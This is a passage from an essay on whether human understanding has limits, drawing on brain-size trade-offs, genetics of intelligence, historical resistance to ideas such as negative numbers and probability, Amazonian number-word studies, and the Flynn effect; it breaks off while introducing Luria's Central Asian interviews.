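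The measured pace of human thought gives a reason to doubt that connecting a brain to a computer would help much. Elon Musk wants to build such a connection because he finds speaking and writing too slow, but an article in Scientific American suggests that he would probably be disappointed, since thought runs at about the same pace. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* likewise suggests that the speed at which a person forms their next decision may increase less than the speed of the connection. To help much, the hardware Deutsch proposes adding to the brain would therefore need to change how the brain thinks, not just how fast it receives data. But the existing measurements come from ordinary bodies and keyboards, so they can't rule out a better result with a device that nobody has built yet.

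People can still learn a great deal at 10 bits per second. A student who took in text at this rate for five hours a day would get through about 330 million characters, or 66 million words, in five years. That is more than 400 long textbooks, and few subjects need nearly that many. But the rate does limit how long an explanation one person can take in. In 80 years of 16-hour days, a person would take in about 17 billion bits, or roughly two gigabytes. If an explanation couldn't be shortened below that length, no one person could take it all in, although a large team might divide it up.

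### Why brains are not bigger

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig doubt that evolution, or people themselves, could easily increase how much a mind can hold. Their 2011 paper, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, argues that any gain in thinking ability is likely to bring problems. They compare intelligence with height. Being eight feet tall might be useful, but most hearts could not pump blood that high. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a much wider pelvis would make it harder for her to walk.

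Hills and Hertwig argue that mental abilities also trade off against each other. People need concentration to finish anything, but too much of it keeps them from noticing when it would be better to stop. They cite a study in which modafinil, a drug that keeps people alert, improved performance in people with lower IQs but not in those with higher IQs. Too good a memory can also be a problem. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii who seemed able to remember anything but had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression.

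Larger brains are also harder to wire. A thousand neurons can form 499,500 pairs, and two thousand can form 1,999,000, so doubling the neurons roughly quadruples the wires needed to connect every pair. Real brains save space by connecting each neuron to only a small fraction of the rest, but then a signal may have to pass through more neurons. Signals also have to travel farther in a larger brain, and the thick fibres that carry them faster take up more room. The neuroscientist Michel Hofman has argued that wiring takes up a growing share of the brain as it gets bigger, so each increase in size brings less benefit, and beyond some size, further growth would do harm.

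These are good reasons why natural selection did not give our ancestors bigger brains, but weaker reasons to think that a better brain is impossible. Our ancestors would have struggled to find an extra meal a day to fuel a bigger brain, but today many people have more food than they need, and surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too big for the birth canal. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. That limit matters a lot for a hunter-gatherer, but a building full of computers can use far more power. Hofman's wiring problem is harder to avoid because signals take time to cross any machine, though electronic signals travel far faster than nerve impulses.

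### What differences between people suggest

Differences between people are more direct evidence that the brain could be better. Some healthy people find mathematics much easier than others do, which would not happen if the human mind were already at a physical maximum. Part of that variation is genetic. Researchers have linked many genetic variants to intelligence test scores, nearly all with tiny effects, and nobody has the favourable version of every one.

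A simplified model shows how much room this might leave. Suppose 10,000 places in the genome each come in two versions, and the better version at each place raises a test score by the same small amount. If everyone has an even chance of getting the better version at each place, the average person has 5,000 of them. The standard deviation, which measures how widely people are spread around the average, is √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50, so about two-thirds of people have between 4,950 and 5,050. The highest count among 100 billion people would be only about 5,335. A person with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above the average. The physicist Stephen Hsu has used reasoning like this to argue that people far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived are genetically possible.

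Farm animals show that breeding can push a trait well beyond its old range. When Canadian researchers gave the same feed to a strain of chicken from 1957 and a strain from 2005, the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks. But fast-growing chickens often have leg and heart problems, the kind of trade-off that Hills and Hertwig expect.

The figure of 100 standard deviations should not be taken literally. The model adds up tiny genetic effects as though they never interfered with one another, but researchers have measured those effects only in people with ordinary mixtures of genes. Some of the variants may raise scores by making people more patient in school, and others may damage health when one person carries many of them. Test scores also rank people against one another, so nobody knows what a mind that far off the scale could do. The twentieth-century rise in average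 scores can't settle this, because it was much too fast to be genetic.

It seems safe to conclude that minds somewhat better than any living person's are possible, even with human genes. It is less clear what such a mind would be better at. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* argues that the ability to reason about new problems depends on much more than how many things a person can hold in mind. Someone far above the present range might see a five-way interaction at a glance, or might hold four things in mind like everyone else but be much better at choosing them.

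## Historical cases of concepts that earlier people lacked

Archimedes could presumably hold about as many things in mind as a student can today, but he lacked ideas that the student picks up in a term. What such a gap says about human limits depends on how it came about:

- Nobody had the idea. This shows that it was hard to invent, but it may have been easy to learn.
- Experts had the idea and rejected it. It may have been hard to accept, or its supporters may have explained it badly.
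- People had good teachers and plenty of time, and still could not learn the idea. Only a case like this would be direct evidence of a ceiling.

History offers many ideas that nobody had thought of or that experts turned down. Failures to learn are much harder to find.

### Negative numbers

In 1758 Francis Maseres, an English lawyer and mathematician, published a long book arguing that algebra should do without negative numbers. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Maseres, Francis* (2008), he had graduated from Cambridge with highest honours in both classics and mathematics. Yet he held that the statement "−5 times −5 is +25" either meant only that 5 times 5 is 25 or was "mere nonsense or unintelligible jargon".

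Maseres knew about the negative numbers he rejected. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta had stated rules for them in the seventh century, as the teaching website NRICH notes, and leading mathematicians in Britain and on the Continent were using them freely. But if a number is an amount of something, it is hard to see how it could be less than nothing. British algebraists often took a negative answer to mean that the problem had been stated incorrectly, according to notes from the University of Cambridge. Augustus De Morgan later gave an example. A father is 56 and his son is 29. In how many years will the father be twice as old as the son? Solving 56 + *x* = 2(29 + *x*) gives −2. The father was twice as old two years ago, so the question should have been about the past.

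Rewording each problem like this works, but it takes a lot of work. The equation *x*² + 2*x* = 15 has the solutions 3 and −5, and *x*² = 2*x* + 15 has the solutions 5 and −3. Anyone who accepts negative numbers can solve both with one formula. Maseres had to treat them as different kinds of equation with different rules, and he filled three hundred large pages with the basic rules and quadratic and cubic equations.

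The rule he called jargon follows from two assumptions, that −5 and 5 add up to 0 and that negative numbers obey the ordinary laws of arithmetic. Then

(−5) × (−5 + 5) = (−5) × 0 = 0,

and multiplying out the left side gives (−5) × (−5) + (−5) × 5 = 0. Five debts of 5 make a debt of 25, so the second term is −25 and the first must be +25. A critic could still ask why laws that people had learned by counting sheep should apply to things that are not amounts.

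George Peacock, a Cambridge mathematician, found a way around the objection in 1830. He separated arithmetical algebra, in which letters stand only for positive whole numbers, from "symbolical algebra", which studies the rules for combining symbols regardless of their meaning. Notes from the University of Oxford describe the obvious worry that results about meaningless symbols might not be true of anything. De Morgan shared this worry at first. Pycior (1982), in *Early criticism of the symbolical approach to algebra*, finds him uneasy in 1828 about the method's "mathematical meaning & bearings", but he later took up the method with enthusiasm. The critics of negative numbers helped to bring about this change in algebra. One of them was Maseres's ally William Frend, who had come second in his year in mathematics at Cambridge. Swetz, in *Mathematical Treasures*, credits the dispute over Frend's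 denial of negative numbers with helping to force a more careful look at the foundations of arithmetic.

William Schaaf, who wrote the dictionary entry, suspects that Maseres rejected negative numbers because he could not understand them. If so, a very able man failed at something that eleven-year-olds now manage. But they have help he didn't have, such as a number line on which multiplying by −1 turns you to face the other way, so doing it twice leaves you facing the way you started. Some of them probably know only the rule that "two minuses make a plus" and use it without understanding it.

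### Sharing the stakes in an unfinished game

Two equally good players put up the same stake and agree that the first to win six rounds will take everything. They have to stop when one has won five rounds and the other three. How should they divide the money?

A teaching page from Utah State University traces this version to a 1494 book by the Italian friar Luca Pacioli, *Summa de arithmetica geometria proportioni et proportionalita*. Pacioli describes a slightly different game, played with a ball to 60 points and stopped at 50 to 20. He divides the stakes in proportion to the scores, as merchants divided the profits of a trading company according to what each had put in. At five rounds to three, his rule divides the stakes 5:3.

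In 1556 Tartaglia pointed out in *La prima parte del general trattato di numeri, et misure* that under this rule a player leading 1–0 would take everything. He proposed that the leader take back his own stake plus a share of his opponent's, equal to his lead divided by the length of the game. A lead of two rounds in a game to six would earn a third of the opponent's stake, so the total would be divided 2:1. He had little faith in any answer and thought the question was one for judges rather than for calculation, because people would find grounds to dispute any solution.

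Girolamo Cardano had already come closer to solving the problem of points in 1539. Cheng (2000), in *The Origin of Probability and The Problem of Points*, describes his example of a game to 19 that stops at 18 to 9. The leader needs one more win and the other player needs ten, but under Pacioli's rule the leader gains only a third of his opponent's stake. Cardano saw that the division should depend on how many rounds each player still needs, but his formula for combining those numbers was a guess.

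Two French mathematicians, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat, solved the problem in letters they exchanged in 1654. Fermat listed the ways the game could have ended. With the score at five to three, three more rounds would certainly settle it, and those rounds have eight equally likely outcomes. The player who is behind must win all three rounds, which happens in one of the eight outcomes, so the fair division of the stakes is 7:1.

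Pascal worked backwards from the end of the game. Suppose each player has staked 32 coins, for a total of 64. If the score were five rounds each, the player now leading would be entitled to half, or 32. At five to four, the next round would leave him with either 64 or 32, so his position is worth 48, halfway between them. At five to three, the next round would leave him with either 64 or 48, so his position is worth 56. The other player gets 8, so the split is again 7:1. The worked example in Pascal and Fermat's *Correspondence on the Problem of Points* is a game to three, but the sums are the same because only the number of rounds each player still needs matters.

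| Whose rule | Year | What it counts | Leader's share at 5–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacioli | 1494 | rounds each player has won | 62.5% |
| Cardano | 1539 | rounds each player needs, by a guessed formula | 85.7% |
| Tartaglia | 1556 | the size of the lead | 66.7% |
| Pascal and Fermat | 1654 | ways the game could end | 87.5% |

Even then, good mathematicians had trouble with Fermat's method. Gilles de Roberval objected that it counted rounds that would never take place, because play would stop once someone had won. Pascal replied that the players could agree to play the extra rounds anyway without changing who won. But Pascal went wrong when he applied the method to three players, as the treatise *On Probability* recounts. Some of the imaginary sequences gave two players the wins they needed, and he did not see at first that the prize should go to whoever got them first.

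Someone had solved a case of the problem long before, in an Italian manuscript from about 1400 that Cheng describes. It considers a game to three wins, stopped when one player leads two to nothing. Its unknown author reasons that each player would gain the same amount by winning a given round, and concludes that the leader should get seven-eighths of the stakes. This is correct, but the text then goes wrong and breaks off. There is no sign that anyone built on it. So a person could have this idea in 1400 without any probability theory, and the idea could then disappear for 250 years because nobody passed it on.

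People had gambled for thousands of years, so they had plenty of opportunity to notice how chances work. According to Cheng, the historian Ivo Schneider suggested that merchants' risk-sharing contracts made such problems worth solving. Pacioli's mistake fits this explanation fairly well. He borrowed his method from a kind of contract that divides what partners have already earned, but solving the problem required estimating the value of what had not happened yet.

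### D'Alembert's two tosses

Jean d'Alembert, one of the best mathematicians of the eighteenth century, was an editor of the *Encyclopédie* and wrote its 1754 article on heads or tails, *Croix ou pile*. In it he asks for the odds of getting at least one head in two tosses. Every other author gave the odds as 3 to 1, because three of the four possible outcomes (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails) include a head. D'Alembert objected that the game ends if the first toss is heads. He counted only three outcomes (heads, tails-heads and tails-tails) and concluded that the odds are 2 to 1.

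D'Alembert repeated Roberval's objection a century after Pascal had answered it. D'Alembert's list of outcomes is complete, but the outcomes are not equally likely. Heads on the first toss happens half the time, while tails then heads happens a quarter of the time because it requires a specific result on each of two tosses.

Louis Necker, a mathematics professor in Geneva, explained this to D'Alembert in a letter and added a second argument. He considered a player who throws a die with three faces, A, B and C, up to four times, hoping for an A. D'Alembert's way of counting gives 15 winning outcomes and 16 losing ones. However many throws are allowed, the losing outcomes outnumber the winning ones by one, so by this count the player never has an even chance. In fact, the chance of getting an A within four throws is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%.

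In his 1757 article *Gageure*, D'Alembert printed Necker's letter and said that the objections deserved attention. He still found it hard to see how the advantage could be threefold when only two outcomes won. He could have settled the matter by tossing a coin. In 300 games, the usual theory predicts about 225 wins and his predicts 200, and luck would rarely shift the total by more than 15.

D'Alembert had the correct method, a patient teacher and as much mathematical ability as almost anyone alive, but he was not convinced. Pascal had a similar experience with the Chevalier de Méré, the gambler who had brought him the problem of the stakes. Pascal told Fermat that de Méré had "a very good mind", but that nobody could get him to accept that a line can be divided forever. These were failures to teach particular individuals. Necker understood what d'Alembert did not, and so do many teenagers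 today, although some make his mistake first.

### Curved space

Euclid based his geometry on five assumptions. The fifth is equivalent to saying that through any point not on a given straight line, there is exactly one line parallel to the given line. This assumption seemed less obvious than the other four, and for some two thousand years mathematicians tried to prove it from them.

In 1733 the Italian priest Girolamo Saccheri assumed that Euclid's parallel postulate was false, hoping to reach a contradiction. He proved many theorems about a geometry in which a point has many parallels to a given line and the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. He found no real contradiction, but declared the results repugnant to the nature of the straight line. He had worked out a good part of a new geometry and then rejected it. About a century later Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia and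 János Bolyai in Hungary published much the same geometry as a discovery. Carl Friedrich Gauss had reached it too, but did not publish it because he feared an outcry. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami built a model of the new geometry inside ordinary geometry, which showed that if the new geometry contained a contradiction, Euclid's did too.

"Curved space" is easier to understand when someone says what to measure. If surveyors on a perfectly round Earth walked 10,000 kilometres from the North Pole in every direction, they would reach the equator, a circle 40,000 kilometres long. On a flat surface, a circle with that radius would have a circumference of 2π × 10,000 kilometres, or about 62,800 kilometres. The surveyors can therefore tell that their surface is curved without leaving it. In 1854 Bernhard Riemann extended this kind of measurement to spaces of three or more dimensions, which can be curved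 without a larger space around them.

Albert Einstein used Riemann's mathematics in his 1915 theory of gravity, but did not find it easy. When his former teacher Hermann Minkowski recast Einstein's earlier theory as the geometry of a four-dimensional space-time, Einstein reportedly dismissed this as superfluous learning. He later found that he needed it, and asked Marcel Grossmann, a friend and mathematics professor, for help. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the figure calculated from Newton's theory, and astronomers measured roughly that amount during an eclipse in 1919. Today GPS engineers correct for satellite clocks that would otherwise gain about 38 millionths of a second a day, long enough for light to travel 11 kilometres.

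In 1781 Immanuel Kant argued that space is the form in which human minds must perceive things, and he took its geometry to be Euclid's. He allowed that other beings might perceive differently, but he came close to saying that people could never conceive of space in any other way. He turned out to be wrong about what theories people could develop, though he may still be right about what they can picture. Boudry and colleagues observe that physicists who learn Einstein's theory remain anchored in the pictures of older physics, in which a state is a list of quantities such as an object's position and speed.

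### Quantum mechanics

In quantum mechanics, physicists gave up even those pictures, and a simple experiment shows why. A half-silvered mirror splits a beam of light into two paths, and a second one recombines them in front of two detectors, A and B. Physicists can arrange the paths so that when they send in photons (particles of light) one at a time, A detects every photon and B detects none. If they then block one path, half the photons hit the block, a quarter reach A, and a quarter reach B, which detected none when both paths were open.

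Ordinary probability doesn't allow this, because opening another route to B could only increase the chance of getting there. Quantum mechanics gives each route an *amplitude*, which can be negative, and the probability is the square of the total. The amplitudes for the two routes to B are +1/2 and −1/2, so they cancel. For A, both are +1/2, so they add up to 1, and the probability is also 1. With one path blocked, each detector's amplitude is either +1/2 or −1/2, so its probability is 1/4. Anyone who can use negative numbers, which Maseres rejected, can do this sum. In general, amplitudes are complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Boudry and colleagues note that nothing in everyday experience corresponds to them, and that many physics students already struggle with ordinary probability.

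Practice gives physicists better intuitions, partly because they learn to borrow from subjects they know better. The uncertainty principle, for example, limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum. This is less strange if one thinks of particles as waves rather than tiny balls, because a short burst of any wave, including sound, has no exact wavelength, and a particle's momentum depends on its wavelength. Physicists can also write quantum mechanics in other ways, each of which makes different things easy to see. One version replaces the amplitudes with a function that looks like an ordinary map of probabilities but can be negative.

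Physicists still disagree about what quantum mechanics describes. In a survey of more than 1,100 physicists that Nature published in 2025, just over a third favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional textbook view, and about 15% favoured many worlds. The main interpretations give the same predictions for nearly every experiment anyone can perform, so physicists may be divided because they lack the evidence to choose between them. This can look like a failure to understand despite a century of excellent teaching, but some physicists may already have a correct understanding that they can't prove to the others. In that case, they are limited by evidence, and a more powerful mind with the same evidence might be no better off.

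### Languages with few number words

Nobody can test Maseres or d'Alembert, but researchers have tested living people who have no words for ideas that most others take for granted. These people don't use something that many cultures do, but that doesn't make them relics of an earlier age. Comrie and Zamponi (2025) review languages that have no number words, not even for "one". The best known is Pirahã, which several hundred people speak along a river in the Brazilian Amazon.

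In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), Gordon reported tests on seven Pirahã adults, with most of the data from four men. He laid out a row of batteries and asked each person to match it. They did well with two or three batteries, but with more they were right only about three-quarters of the time. They did worse when they had to rotate the row mentally or remember it. In another task, he dropped nuts into a can, took them out one at a time, and asked after each whether any were left. They made mistakes with even the smallest numbers.

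The Pirahã estimated roughly as well as American college students do when they can't count, with a typical error of about 15% of the number of objects. Gordon concluded that people without number words cannot represent exact quantities even as small as four or five, a rare case of language determining what people can think.

Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, repeated the tests with 14 adults and got a different result on the simplest one. Using spools of thread and balloons, people matched rows correctly in 54 of 56 trials, including rows of up to ten. Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's batteries had rolled around on an uneven surface. Their participants did badly when the experimenters hid the spools (24 of 56 correct) or dropped them into a cup one by one (12 of 36). So these people knew they needed an exact match, but could not keep an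 exact number in mind once the objects were out of sight. On this view, number words are a tool for remembering quantities, like notches on a stick.

The language has even fewer number words than Gordon had thought. When Frank and colleagues started with one spool and added more, everyone used *hói* for one. When they started with ten and took spools away, people used *hói* for as many as six, so it seems to mean something like "few".

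Everett (2013), in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, describes a further test on 14 speakers who had not taken part before. They did exactly as well as Frank's participants when they had to remember the row or turn it, but got only 32 of 56 simple matches right. Everett suspects that the villages differ, because his collaborator Keren Madora had made up number words in Pirahã and practised them with people in the village that Frank's team visited. If this explains the difference, a little teaching was enough to improve simple matching considerably.

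Everett mentions in a footnote that many attempts to teach the Pirahã mathematics have failed. His father, the linguist Daniel Everett, wrote that he and Madora held evening classes for eight months in 1980, after the Pirahã asked for help because they feared traders were cheating them. By his account, nobody learned to count to ten or to add three and one.

Of the recorded cases, this comes closest to people being unable to learn a concept they were taught. It is still weak evidence of a limit on human understanding, because the students were adults, had one pair of teachers, and had little use for exact numbers outside the classroom. Nobody seriously doubts that a Pirahã baby who grew up in São Paulo would learn to count. The classes do suggest that an idea can be very hard to learn as an adult if nothing else in a person's culture uses it.

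Evidence from another Amazonian people, the Mundurukú, supports the view that number words are a tool. In *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group* (2004), Pierre Pica and colleagues tested speakers of Mundurukú, a language with no words for numbers above five. The speakers could compare and add large collections of dots approximately, but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five. According to American Scientist's *Can You Count Your Chickens?*, they seem to have estimated the answers to subtraction problems, while a French comparison group calculated them.

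Brazilian villagers and French people differ in schooling and much else besides language, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of language. *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi, 2022) therefore compared 30 adults within one people, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, some of whom can count much higher than others. On a matching task, each person tended to switch from exact answers to estimates at about the highest number they could count to. People who count higher may also have had more practice with numbers generally, so number words may not explain the whole difference. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026), twelve speakers of Awetý, which has exactly twenty number words, did about as well as Portuguese speakers on exact tasks up to twenty.

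Tools for representing numbers need not be words. Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, notes that the beads on an abacus can stand for very large numbers. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports that Australian children whose languages lack words for large exact numbers did as well as English-speaking children in Melbourne on one set of tasks by keeping track of where the objects were. People also develop number words when they need them. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* describes how speakers of these Amazonian languages, most of which had established words only for one and two, have begun to invent number expressions and borrow Spanish ones under economic pressure.

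### How people cross a conceptual gap

The historian Thomas Kuhn thought that the gap between old and new theories involved more than missing facts. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he called such theories *incommensurable*, a term from geometry, where no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Similarly, rival theories may have no common vocabulary. After Copernicus, the word "planet" came to include the Earth and exclude the sun and the moon, which had both counted as planets before. Several other words changed meaning too.

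Kuhn came to this view in 1947, while reading Aristotle on motion. Much of it seemed absurd, and he could not see how so great a thinker had written it. Then he realised that Aristotle used "motion" for change of every kind, including an acorn growing into an oak and a sick man getting well. With that meaning, the passages made sense. Kuhn later compared this to learning a foreign language, which people can do even when it contains words that have no translation in their own. So incommensurability is very different from cognitive closure, since a historian can learn to think in both theories.

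Scientists often don't adopt a new concept, either because they don't bother to learn it or because they can't bring themselves to accept it. Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774 but went on explaining fire by the older phlogiston theory until he died thirty years later. Thomas Kuhn quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die. If Planck was right, a society can adopt a concept that many of its members never accept, but this takes about a generation each time.

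Kuhn says more about why people resist new concepts than about how they acquire them. The psychologist Susan Carey offers an explanation of how they do in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), with counting as her main example. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" as they would a nursery rhyme. They give one toy when asked for one, but a handful when asked for three. Some months later they understand "two", and then, after more time, "three". Then, often at around three and a half or four, they can suddenly give any number in the list.

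Carey argues that the counting rhyme works as a set of placeholders. The child links the first few words to groups small enough to recognise at a glance, then notices that each next word means one more. The later words get their meaning from their place in the list. Similarly, Peacock's followers used the rules for negative numbers before agreeing on what they meant, and students can calculate with amplitudes for years before they develop a feel for them. The Pirahã have no such list, which may be one reason lessons in adding had so little effect.

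Jerry Fodor, who thought that for every mind there must be thoughts it cannot think, also denied that learning could produce a new basic concept. He argued that to learn what a word means, you have to guess its meaning and test the guess, and you can't guess a meaning you can't think. Carey answers that the child starts with meaningless words in a fixed order, not with a guess about what they mean. Lance Rips and colleagues raised another difficulty in 2006. A child who knows the words up to ten and the rule "next word, one more" might just as well have learned numbers that start again after ten, like the hours on a clock. They argued that the child must therefore get the idea that numbers go on forever from somewhere else.

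This disagreement affects whether human understanding has a ceiling. If Carey is right, what people can think depends on the symbols their culture gives them, and cultures can always invent more. If Fodor is right, mathematicians since Brahmagupta have been drawing on a stock of possible thoughts that was there from the start, and that stock may run out. History fits both accounts, because both allow for everything people have learned so far.

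### Old intuitions under new learning

Students may pass their physics exams and still reason with ideas from earlier centuries. In a 1980 study, Michael McCloskey and colleagues showed university students a drawing of a curved tube lying flat on a table and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it left the tube. The ball goes straight, because nothing is left to turn it. Across several problems like this, over half of the students made striking mistakes, and many of them had taken physics. A common mistake was to draw the ball continuing to curve. McCloskey compared their reasoning with the medieval theory of impetus, in which a thrown object carries an internal force that gradually runs out.

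However, people know more than their drawings suggest. Mary Kaiser and colleagues found in 1986 that students did much better when asked about water coming out of a curled garden hose. They had seen that happen, but seem not to have connected it with the ball.

In 2012 Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested whether the old ideas remain in people who know the right answer. They asked 150 college students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. Science and common sense agreed on some statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and disagreed on others, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". Although the students had learned most of these facts years before, they were slower and less accurate when science and common sense disagreed, in all ten subjects tested, from fractions to germs.

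Intuitions that conflict with science affect experts too. Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill found in 2009 that even biology professors took longer to say that plants are alive than that animals are. Deborah Kelemen and colleagues reported in 2013 that physical scientists at leading American universities were more likely to accept statements such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" when they had to answer quickly. Shtulman and Kelsey Harrington found in 2016 that professional scientists were still slower when science and intuition conflicted.

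These results somewhat weaken the optimistic meta-induction, the argument that people will get used to quantum mechanics as they got used to a moving Earth. Apparently even the moving Earth has not quite become intuitive after four centuries. But the delays are short, and the experts mostly get the answers right. Old intuitions seem to slow people down when they use a new idea, but not to prevent them from using it. If every new theory conflicts with the intuitions of a small child, each generation will be slowed in the same way, because children will keep starting with the same intuitions.

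### What the record leaves out

Every gap in this history has closed for somebody, because a historian can describe a missing concept only if someone now has it. Suppose that a complete account of the world would take a thousand big ideas and that people can grasp only fifty. Once they had found forty, their history would describe forty closed gaps. People who could eventually grasp all thousand would write the same history after finding forty. We therefore can't learn which group we belong to by counting past successes, for the same reason that the alien anthropologists' report could contain only their mistakes.

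A similar bias applies to individuals. We know what Maseres and d'Alembert refused to believe because they wrote books, but most of the students who sat through lectures on the same subjects and understood nothing left no record. When people say that students now learn probability, they are describing the ones who passed.

Clever people's failure to solve a problem can mislead us about how hard it is. Cardano and Tartaglia both got the wrong answer to a problem that now takes a few lines to solve.

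A fairer test would start with a list of questions written before anyone knew which would be answered. The German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond provided one in 1880, in a lecture on seven "world riddles". He thought people would never solve three of them: the nature of matter and force, the origin of motion, and the origin of simple sensations. He was unsure about free will. He thought the origin of life, the apparent design of living things, and the origin of thought and language might eventually be explained.

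Du Bois-Reymond's record so far is mixed. Physicists have learned a lot about matter, though he might say that they have described what it does and not what it is. Biologists can explain most of the apparent design in nature and have made some progress on how life began. Nobody has an accepted explanation of why a brain has sensations, and a century after du Bois-Reymond, Colin McGinn argued that humans cannot find one. The 146 years that this riddle has stayed open are little evidence that it is unsolvable, since mathematicians took two thousand years to settle whether the parallel postulate could be proved.

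## A century of intelligence test scores

Intelligence tests provide evidence about how ordinary people thought, whereas the history of ideas mostly records what a few exceptional people understood. Psychologists have given the tests to millions of people since the early twentieth century, and average scores have risen greatly. Few psychologists take the rise literally, since it would mean that most of our great-grandparents could barely think, but they disagree about what it does mean. In several countries, the rise has stopped or reversed.

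### How scores rose

An IQ score compares a person with a sample of other people. The test's publisher gives the questions to a large group that represents the population, sets the group's average at 100, and counts each standard deviation as 15 points. Suppose the group averages 30 correct answers with a standard deviation of 6. Someone who gets 36 right then has an IQ of 115, and someone who gets 18 right has an IQ of 70, which is lower than about 98% of people.

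Publishers repeat this with a new sample every decade or two, so the average IQ returns to 100 each time. If the new sample averages 33 correct answers, a person who gets 36 right has an IQ of only about 107. To find out whether people are doing better, researchers have to give the same test to different generations, or give the same people both the old version and the new one.

Psychologists noticed rising scores in the 1930s and 1940s but mostly blamed sampling errors, according to Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed that scores had risen in all fourteen countries for which he had data, and the rise became known as the *Flynn effect*. Pietschnig and Voracek combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with nearly four million people in total. The gains differed by type of test:

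| Type of test | Example of a task | Average gain per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid (reasoning that needs little knowledge) | Continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4.1 points |
| Spatial | Decide whether two drawings show the same cube | 3.0 points |
| Full-scale | A mixture of tasks | 2.8 points |
| Crystallized (learned knowledge) | Name the capital of a country | 2.1 points |

Full-scale IQ scores rose by about 29 points between 1909 and 2013, an average of 0.28 points a year. They rose by about 0.7 points a year between the world wars but only 0.2 a year during World War II. Gains on knowledge tests had almost stopped by the late 1980s, while reasoning scores kept rising at about half their earlier rate.

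### The paradox

A rise of 30 points is two standard deviations, so the average person of 1909 would score about 70 on recent norms, and half the population would score lower. Psychologists treat a score of about 70 as one sign of intellectual disability, although a diagnosis also requires serious difficulty with everyday life. People in 1909 ran railways, banks and farms, and nowhere near half of them had such difficulty.

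The encyclopedia article *Flynn effect* quotes a calculation by the psychologist Ulric Neisser that Americans in 1932 would have averaged about 80 on modern norms. On a bell curve centred on 80, a quarter of people score below 70, and about one in 2,300 scores above 130.

Flynn thought the top of the scale was just as puzzling. The average score of young Dutch men on a reasoning test for military service rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982. A rise that large increases the share of people above 130, a common cut-off for giftedness, from about 2% to 25%. If a quarter of young Dutch men had really become gifted, people should have noticed.

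The 30-point total is less certain than these examples. No single test covers the whole world from 1909 to 2013, so Pietschnig and Voracek added up many shorter comparisons on different tests, and errors can accumulate when comparisons are combined this way. The Dutch men answered the same questions in both years, so such errors can't explain their 20-point gain.

### General ability and changing questions

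People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold* and summarise it with a single number called the *general factor*, or *g*. A test's *loading* measures how closely its scores follow g.

Researchers can use loadings to check whether a rise in g explains a rise in scores. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and a test of copying symbols has one of 0.5. If g rose by 10 points and nothing else changed, vocabulary scores would rise by 8 points and copying scores by 5. If copying scores rise by 10 points and vocabulary scores stay the same, people have become better at copying symbols, and a rise in g can't explain the improvement.

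A second check is whether the test has *measurement invariance*, meaning that people of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever generation they belong to. A question about a well-known politician of the 1950s would fail this check, because it gets harder as people forget him. When many questions change in difficulty like this, a change in the average score may reflect changes in the test rather than in the people who take it.

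Changes in how test questions work over time have misled researchers before. In 2015 psychologists reported a decline in French adults' performance on a standard IQ test between 1999 and 2009. But others reanalysed the data and found that the questions worked differently for the two groups and that there was no evidence of a decline, as Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024) recount in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*.

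### Scientific spectacles

Flynn's own explanation was that people had put on "scientific spectacles". In his view, people around 1900 cared mainly about what things were useful for, while people today sort things into categories and reason about situations they have never seen. One of his examples was a test question about what a dog and a rabbit have in common. Someone in 1900 might say that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which is true, but the examiner wants to hear that both are mammals.

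A harder question of this type asks how dusk and dawn are alike. In *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*, Fox and Mitchum quote the train of thought that Flynn and a colleague imagined for a child who answers it well. The child first thinks about getting up and going to bed, then about how pretty the sky is, and rejects both before deciding that dusk and dawn separate day from night. Flynn believed that children today are less likely than their grandparents were to stop at the first answer.

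Flynn assumed that these habits changed from one generation to the next. *Reframing the clouded scientific spectacles of the Flynn effect* (2023) points out that changes within people's lifetimes could also raise average scores, and that researchers have often ignored this distinction. Either way, the habits would be learned, like the number words that help people keep track of exact quantities.

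### White bears

Flynn drew on interviews conducted in Central Asia in the early 1930s by Alexander Luria, who also studied the man with the extraordinary memory. The Soviet government was forcing farmers onto collective farms and opening village schools, so Luria could compare peasants who couldn't read with neighbours who had some schooling. Luria's *The Making of Mind* describes how his team slipped problems resembling local riddles into long conversations in tea houses and around campfires.

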